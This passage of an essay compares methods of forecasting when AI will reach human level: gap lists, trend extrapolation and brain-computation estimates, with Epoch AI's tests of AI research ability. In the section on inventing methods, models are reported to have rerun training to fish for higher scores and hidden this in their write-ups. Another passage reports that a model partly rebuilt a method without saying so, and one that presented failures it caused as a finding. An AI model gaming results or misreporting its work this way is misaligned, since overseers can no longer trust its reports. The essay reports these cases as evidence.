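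| Write a publishable article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Around the end of 2028 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho doesn't expect to lose his job when AI can do the last of these tasks. If AI becomes better than the staff at preparing questions for Epoch AI's podcast, the hard part of the work becomes asking good follow-up questions during the recording, which nobody had thought to list. He argues that people who reduce a job to a few tasks and predict when AI will be able to do them will tend to produce timelines that are too short.

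Critics who expect later dates have in mind a list of research problems, each of which could take decades. Ho started from a list of work tasks that he expects AI to master within three years, and the main risk with such a list is that it leaves something out. Neither approach has a consistent bias that a forecaster could correct for.

### Lists, trends and brains

Forecasters who distrust lists mostly extend a measured trend, or estimate how much computation a brain performs and when machines will match it. Both methods, like lists, have a mixed record.

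| Method | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Listing gaps | Brooks, 2018: no program will qualify for an MIT degree before 2068 | Written work within reach by 2026 |
| Trend | Wiblin, July 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic on track for over $200 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year | About $100 billion for frontier AI in the autumn |
| Brain computation | Hans Moravec, 1988: human-level AI in 2010 | Wrong |
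| Brain computation | Ray Kurzweil, about 2000: late 2020s | Not yet due, and plausible |
| Brain computation | Cotra, 2020: about 2050 | Not yet due, but probably too late |

Extrapolating trends has the best record on the question that list-makers got most wrong. By 2020 researchers had published scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. 80,000 Hours notes that GPT-4 did not surprise people who followed that work, because it continued the trend. A list of missing abilities gave no comparable reason to expect GPT-4.

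But the pace of a trend can change. Wiblin reports that METR's time horizons doubled every seven months until the middle of 2024 and about every four months after that. Starting from one hour in March 2025, the slower rate gives about seven hours by November 2026, and the faster one gives 32. METR reported up to 27 hours on its new tasks, so a forecaster who had used the slower rate, which seemed safer because it had the longer record, would have been too low by a factor of almost four.

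Even people who follow the trends closely can be badly wrong. Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article, forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had saturated the benchmark by September 2026. Extending short trends can also produce forecasts that are too high. Wiblin calculated that naively extending Anthropic's recent growth would make its revenue equal to world GDP in early 2028, and he noted that the growth figures were averages over very short periods.

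Brain-based estimates don't require naming gaps, since they depend only on computing power, but nobody knows how much is enough. In 1999, Moravec moved the date he had given in 1988 from 2010 to 2040. People also may not know what to run on a computer that is powerful enough. Even so, a forecast of the late 2020s made in about 2000 now looks better than most forecasts AI researchers made in 2016.

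These methods are hard to rank because they forecast different things. Most of the trend forecasts cover a year or two, the surviving brain-based ones aren't due yet, and lists rarely include dates. For anything measurable over the next year or two, trends are clearly the better guide.

A rising trend can make it easy to miss a gap that isn't closing. Suppose software engineers spend half their time writing code, and AI makes that part ten times as fast. They would do their whole job only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half still takes as long as before. A graph of coding speed would show the tenfold gain but not this limit.

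Sometimes the neglected part of the work improves at a similar rate but starts from a lower level. Epoch AI cites a finding that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen, but grow at a similar rate, roughly two doublings a year. That puts visual computer use about three years behind. A gap like this delays automation by a fixed amount. If some other part of the work weren't improving at all, a list of gaps might reveal that, but extending the coding trend never would.

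### Four reasons for longer timelines

In July 2026 Wiblin thought that full automation of AI research was plausible in 2028. He had shortened his timelines by about a year since January, but he still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s, for four reasons:

- Nobody knows how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people. It might need the insight of a star researcher, or it might manage with mediocre judgement and enormous numbers of fast copies.
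- Some crucial ability may be missing and very hard to train with current methods. His candidates are learning efficiently from little data in unfamiliar areas, and original insight.
- Training on checkable work such as coding may not improve uncheckable work very much. If so, AI could become a superhuman programmer and remain mediocre at running a small business.
- Research may be limited by computing power for experiments, so that automating the researchers makes little immediate difference.

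Only the missing ability is a gap in the usual sense. The other three are doubts about which gaps matter, whether they close together, and how fast research can go. A longer list of missing abilities wouldn't settle any of those doubts.

METR found in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, which is new evidence on the limits of computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration.

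Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much help the researchers must be getting. Suppose better software normally supplies half of all progress and extra computing power supplies the rest. To double the pace of progress while computing power grows no faster than usual, software has to improve three times as fast (½ × 3 + ½ = 2). Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If that matters as much as their labour, the effect of labour grows only with its square root, so tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range at this step is four to nine times. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so the figure today may be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

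By this calculation, Wiblin was partly right about computing power. Limited computing power may have reduced a tenfold increase in effective labour to a twofold increase in progress, which is still a large acceleration. The inputs are rough, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's investigators found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration came from AI.

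### Inventing a method, and doing the office work

AI could be speeding up research a great deal while people still supply most of the good ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models can supply the ideas themselves. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

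Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Its version also made training much slower, and accounting for the slowdown reduces the figure to 15%. Fable 5's technique didn't help at all.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their reasoning showed that they knew they were doing so. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up omitted its reruns.

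Newer models didn't fully match the human method, even though it was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method without saying so, while Fable 5.1 tried it but abandoned it after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble carrying out the idea as well as coming up with it.

Epoch AI also tested models on its ordinary work. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. People would have rejected or revised every result. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered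 chart even after receiving many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. Patel complained about the same kind of failure with his video clips.

The requirements AI fails may be the hard ones, so a 65% score doesn't mean it is 65% of the way to doing the job. But the scores are rising quickly. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% in the November round that Hong reported. If the two rounds are comparable, the leading score rose 17 points between reports published less than a month apart.

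Even if human-level AI were five years away, models in 2026 could easily fail to match a good research paper, so their failure so far is only weak evidence that it is further off. Failure on a similar test in 2029, after several more years of work on the problem and with far more computing power, would be much stronger evidence.

### What lists still do well

Lists are good at predicting where systems will fail. In early 2026, anyone whose list included "judgement on open-ended tasks" could have predicted which parts of Epoch AI's work would go badly. A manager deciding what to delegate needs to know that more than the date of human-level AI. Mollick's experience suggests that such predictions may get harder, since he finds the remaining weaknesses more difficult to describe now that they aren't simple mistakes.

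Lists also help people choose what to measure. On the Remote Labor Index, for example, the success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. A straight line through those two figures reaches 50% in the spring of 2028, and an S-shaped curve reaches it in early 2027. The true curve is unknown, but each new result will help show which projection is closer, a check that nobody could make for an item such as "real understanding".

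A listed gap deserves more weight in a forecast if it has a fixed test, has stayed open despite serious effort, and comes with an explanation of why current methods can't close it. That explanation should also have survived some attempts to disprove it. LeCun's argument about the object on the table was clear, but it failed within months. 80,000 Hours reports that even he now expects AGI in "several years".

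It matters how much effort has gone into closing a gap, because many gaps stay open through neglect, and a neglected gap is hardly evidence of a missing breakthrough. For example, Khoja and Hiscott thought the leading companies' models were weak at handling sound mainly because the companies had other priorities. A start-up called Sesame AI had much better voice models at the time.

| Current gap | Fixed test | Reason to think current methods can't close it | Open despite effort |
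|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Yes, in the AGI definition | Good: developers stop adjusting a model once training ends | Yes, though intense effort is recent |
| Data efficiency | Partly | Good: scaling adds data instead of reducing the need for it | Yes, though models learn more efficiently in unfamiliar environments |
| Messy work | Several, none complete | Moderate: there is little feedback to train on | Closing, from a low starting point |
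| Inventing research methods | Yes, but new | Weak: AI already produces original mathematics | Too early to tell |
| Consistency across tasks | No | None in particular | Hard to tell without a test |

Of the gaps on current lists, continual learning has the strongest case. Kokotajlo, Patel, and Khoja and Hiscott all single it out, though they expect different dates. It may still be unnecessary for some goals, as it was for coding agents.

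A conditional forecast is a good way to use such an item. Suppose a forecaster thinks the continual learning gap has a 50% chance of closing by the end of 2028. They put the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2031 at 60% if the gap closes on time and 15% if it doesn't. Their overall chance is 37.5% (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 15%). At the end of 2028 they will know which of the two numbers to use, and other people can check whether they use it.
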